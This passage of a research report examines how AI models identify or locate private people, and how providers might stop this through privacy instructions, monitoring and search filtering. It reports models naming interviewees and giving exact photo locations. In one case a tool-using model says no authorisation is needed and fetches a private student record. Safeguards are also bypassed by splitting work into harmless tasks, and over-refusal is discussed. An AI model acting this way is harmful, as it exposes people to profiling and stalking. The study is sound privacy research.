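A company can also use the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, to tell a trained model not to identify people. Wen and Li tested such an instruction with 12 setups on 143 of their artificial interviews, each based on a real person whom at least one setup had identified before.

Without a privacy instruction, the setups named the right person 75.1% of the time on average, and the five best did so for 95% to 97% of the interviews. The request openly told them to identify the interviewee, so those five can have refused at most one request in twenty. With the instruction, average accuracy fell to 21.6%, but the effect varied enormously:

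| Setup | Without the instruction | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high reasoning effort | 95.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning effort | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

A model that scores 0% may still have found the person's name or revealed enough to identify them. Across all the setups, 989 answers withheld the name. In 37% of these cases the model had already retrieved the name during its search, and 58% of the answers still described the person in some detail. One answer described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions, which is enough for anyone with a search engine to find the name. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 0%, so a test of the final answer alone would rate them as equally safe, but Gemini retrieved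 the person's name in 62% of cases and Terra in 18%.

The setups also named someone in 727 answers despite the instruction. Judging by the average accuracy, about 370 of these names were right and nearly half were wrong.

### Choosing how much to reveal

A flat rule against identifying people or places would block many harmless answers, and a model could often give a partial answer instead. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to decide how much to include. Under this theory, information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which the sender shared it. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a doctor, but passing it on to an employer breaks the terms on which the patient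 revealed it.

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, applied this to photographs. They selected 1,200 real pictures, most of them with people or other sensitive content. Annotators answered six questions about each one, such as whether the photographer meant to show the place, whether a face was visible, and whether the picture contained clues the photographer had probably overlooked. They then chose how much a model should reveal: nothing specific, the country or city, or the exact location. By this standard, a model should give the exact location for a tourist picture of the Eiffel Tower copy in Las Vegas, but nothing specific for a picture of a protest. Two people annotated the same sample of pictures, and their agreement score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

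The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken and compared the level of detail in the answers with the annotators' choice. They also tested some of the models in a conversation with several questions. The last two columns of the table show the share of photos not taken to show the place for which the model still named an exact location.

| Model | Right level | Too much detail | Too little | Exact location anyway, one question | Exact location anyway, several questions |
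| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 34.7% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 46.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 47.5% | 91.8% |

GPT-5 revealed too much for nearly half the photos. No model chose the right level of detail more often than o3, but its score of 49.7% is not far above the roughly 39% a model would get by always giving an exact location. That estimate comes from models that gave an exact location almost every time under an adversarial prompt and matched the annotators on about 39% of the photos. Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as o3, but it often withheld locations that the annotators thought harmless.

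The 47.6% figure measures how specific GPT-5's answers were, not whether they were true. Only 28.7% of its guesses fell within 1 km of the right place, which means many of the exact locations it gave were wrong. The annotators also had to judge the photographers' wishes from the pictures, since nobody asked them. And because the researchers picked sensitive and difficult photos, GPT-5 probably gives overly specific locations less often in ordinary use.

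Part of the problem is that models don't apply judgements they are able to make. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the annotators' questions as a multiple-choice test, with a rule of thumb for each, it chose the right level 64.7% of the time, 19 percentage points more than when it answered freely. It correctly judged what the photographer had meant to share in 84.5% of cases. Showing it three similar photos with good answers also reduced how often it revealed too much. Training might therefore greatly improve judgements about single photos, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a series of photos that are each harmless on their own.

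### Open requests, hidden purposes and long sessions

People who say that models refuse to profile someone may mean that models refuse an open request to expose a person, that models refuse even when the user hides the purpose, or that models notice harm building up over a session. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Models refuse some requests that openly ask for private information. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of whether refusals in chat carry over to agents with tools, all five models refused to fetch a student's full academic history "without going through the standard access workflow". The four chatbots that EPIC's author asked for a home address also declined. But the best setups in Wen and Li's test almost always obeyed an open instruction to identify an interviewee. One explanation is that models react more to signs of wrongdoing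 in the wording, such as a bypassed procedure, than to the answer's effect on the person, and an instruction to name an interviewee contains no such sign.

Refusals may also be weaker when a model uses tools than when it only answers in chat. In one case from *Behavior Beyond Text*, a model with access to a records tool told the user that no authorisation note was needed, then looked up a student's private record twice. The user worded this request differently from the chat request that all five models refused, so the two examples don't show how much the tool mattered.

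When the purpose is hidden, the best evidence comes from InferLink, a benchmark by Ko and colleagues. Each test has two invented tables of ten people each. One table is anonymised, and exactly one person appears in both. The researchers changed only the request. In one version, the user asks for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks who appears in both tables. In the last, the user names a customer and asks for that person's anonymous record. The results table shows how often each model linked the right person, first without a privacy instruction and then with one.

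| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary analysis | 40% → 5% | 13% → 0% | 77% → 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% → 7% | 85% → 0% | 92% → 7% |
| Find a named customer | 72% → 20% | 85% → 2% | 98% → 3% |

No model refused the ordinary analysis tasks, which didn't ask it to identify anyone, and Claude 4.5 identified someone in about three-quarters of them. Models also rarely refused when openly asked to identify someone. GPT-5's refusal rate for these requests peaked at 25%, for one type of clue.

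Most of the linking was unnecessary, even though comparing reviews with spending means matching the two tables. GPT-5 completed 87% of the ordinary tasks while identifying someone in only 13%. With the privacy instruction, Claude still completed 92%, down from 97%. A model can therefore avoid most of the linking without refusing the task.

The open requests in InferLink are weaker evidence of a failure because they came with respectable reasons. In the published example, the user is checking for fraud or suspects a customer of posting fake reviews, which a company may be entitled to investigate. Ko and colleagues describe Claude's behavior under the privacy instruction as over-refusal because the share of named-customer tasks it completed fell from 99% to 45%. Whether this was too cautious depends on whether the company should have been able to identify the reviewer.

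The limited evidence suggests that models don't guard well against harm that builds up over a session. In the location test by Yang and colleagues, most models revealed more when asked several questions in one conversation. The share of photos for which o3 gave an exact location that the photographer hadn't meant to show rose from 35% to 97%. Some of the increase must come from more pointed questions, but a model that kept track of what it had revealed should have become more careful, and o3 didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, though it also gave some location more often for photos where the annotators wanted none. Safeguards also failed in Li's study of the Anthropic interviews. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li had divided the work into individually harmless tasks.

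Each of these studies covers one photo or one small task. None tests whether a model recognizes that separate chats over a week add up to a profile of someone, which a model without memory of earlier chats couldn't do. A fair test would keep the final profile the same, vary the number of requests leading to it, and record when the model first objects. It would also need harmless sessions of the same length, because otherwise a model that objects to every long conversation would pass without recognizing aggregation.

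### Watching accounts

An AI company can examine everything an account does, rather than one conversation at a time, and this kind of monitoring has already caught some people. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic listed surveillance operations it had found and disrupted between January and July. According to Anthropic, state-linked organisations, their contractors and spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it against dissidents living abroad.

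In October, three researchers from Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital surveillance, published a commentary on these cases. They urged AI companies to notify people affected, improve detection and refusal, and preserve evidence. Notification would be especially useful because someone who learns that a government has profiled them can warn relatives or move. But all the cases in the commentary come from Anthropic's own report, so we can't tell from them how often monitoring fails, only that it sometimes works.

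Monitoring has a base-rate problem, like the one that makes matching unreliable when most targets have no match. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which profile people abusively, and that a monitor flags 80% of the abusers and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 8,000 abusers and about 100,000 innocent users, so only 7% of its alarms are right, too few for the company to sensibly ban people on that basis. If the monitor flagged only accounts that investigate hundreds of strangers, it might wrongly flag just 0.001% of innocent users, or about 1,000 accounts. If it still caught 2,000 abusers, two-thirds of its alarms would be right. Monitoring is therefore better suited to catching mass profiling than to catching a stalker, whose few searches look like anyone else's.

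Monitoring would flag some innocent users, including journalists and people looking for lost relatives, because their searches can look just like a stalker's. It also intrudes on users' privacy, since recognising a pattern over months means keeping and examining months of their conversations.

A company could instead limit what its search tool returns. Wen and Li found that once the right person appeared in a search result, the models named that person 91% of the time, but even the best setup got the person into its results for only 53% of the interviews. Since search is the main obstacle to identification, filtering out results about private people should prevent many identifications. However, Wen and Li estimate that for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, about half the successful identifications would still happen, because those models already knew of the person. Filtering would also hide harmless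 results, and the company would have to decide who counts as private.

Verified access would limit strong search tools to people who prove who they are and why they need them. It works best for people checking their own exposure, because the company can confirm that the searcher and the subject are the same person. These people lose the most from a blanket refusal, which leaves them knowing less about their exposure than an attacker who uses another tool.

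Approval works less well for journalists. A large newspaper could easily get it, but a freelancer in a country that jails reporters might not want to identify themselves to anyone. Police forces, including those that hunt dissidents, could probably get it too. The company could pass on a family's message and let the person found decide whether to answer, as some tracing charities do. That protects someone who is hiding from a violent relative, but it requires staff and patience. The volunteers who read dossiers about themselves disagreed about whether assistants should help with such searches at all.

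### Can providers detect it at all?

Lermen and colleagues think refusals and monitoring might help somewhat, but they doubt that companies can detect and block deanonymisation. Their system summarises, searches and ranks, and companies can't forbid those tasks without making their models useless.

That argument is strongest against a safeguard that checks one request at a time. A company that sees the whole account has more evidence, because matching thousands of profiles takes thousands of similar requests, and the final step is to judge whether two descriptions fit the same person, which is a less ordinary task than writing a summary. The privacy instruction in InferLink also shows that models can recognise linking when told to look for it, at least when given both tables. But a recruiter removing duplicates from a list of applicants makes the same kind of comparison, and an attacker can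 still divide the work between companies. The argument therefore seems right about careful attackers and anyone with a single target. It is less convincing for careless attackers working in bulk, and the operations that Anthropic disrupted suggest that even some state-linked groups leave enough traces to be caught.

Account monitoring does not cover open-weight models, and two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best setups in Wen and Li's full test. The privacy instruction worked well on Kimi K3, but whoever runs an open model writes its instructions and can leave that one out.

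Even then, the attacker usually needs a search engine. In Wen and Li's test, every setup with search used the same commercial search service, whether the model was open or closed. Such a service can see one customer's queries about hundreds of private people, though it can't see the model's reasoning. It could limit or question that customer whichever model wrote the queries, but it would face the same false alarms as an AI company and would know even less about why the customer was searching.
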